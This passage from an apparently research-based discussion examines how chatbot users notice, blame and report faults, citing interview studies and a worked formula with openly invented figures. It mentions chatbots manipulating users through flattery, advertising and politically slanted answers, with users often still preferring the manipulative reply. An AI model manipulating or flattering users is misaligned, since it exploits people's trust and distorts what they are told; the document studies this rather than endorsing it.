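The middle column lists steps that would make sense, and people in the interviews mentioned most of them. In one of Banks's invented chats, the AI advised someone writing a paper to give up logic and embrace chaos. Many participants said they would stop using that model and find another, while others suggested different prompts. Participants also blamed the user and the programmer least in this scenario. That fits the idea that people switch when they think the model itself is broken, but Banks did not match each person's explanation to their plans. Saying that one would leave is also easier than leaving an assistant that holds months of saved chats.

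Shi and colleagues' participants suggested ways to resist manipulation, such as telling the chatbot not to advertise or checking its facts elsewhere. Users can take these steps whether or not they hold the company responsible, so the steps don't show whom they blame. Others felt they could do nothing. One who was unhappy with a politically slanted answer said, "the only thing I can do is not use it".

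Users who recognise a problem do not always act on it, so they can blame a company for flattery and still keep using its product. In 57 of the 310 cases (18%) in which participants recognised a tactic, they still preferred the manipulative answer, for example because they liked the compliment or wanted the summary of a paywalled article. The total of 310 is higher than the paper's average of 7.5 recognised tactics per person implies, perhaps because it includes tactics that participants saw only after the interviewer had explained them.

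Reporting a fault requires more than noticing it. The number of reports a provider receives about a fault is roughly

$$R = N \times d \times b \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of people affected, $d$ is the share who notice, $b$ is the share of those who blame the service rather than themselves or chance, and $r$ is the share of those who report it. Suppose that a fault makes answers vaguer for 10,000 people and that 20% notice. If 30% of them blame the service and 5% of those report it, the provider gets 30 reports. Now suppose that a different fault puts Thai characters into English answers, and that just as many people notice. Hardly anyone would think that their prompt had caused this. If 95% blame the service, the provider gets 95 reports. The figures are invented, but they show how a provider could receive three times as many complaints about one fault as about another that equally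 many people had noticed.

Providers could reduce this loss by letting users report an answer without explaining it. The prompt, the answer and the date give engineers something to compare with their records, even if the user blames the prompt. A thumbs-down button almost does this, but users who blame their own wording may feel it is unfair to press it. A neutral question such as "Did this answer do what you needed?" would let them report a problem without deciding whose fault it was.
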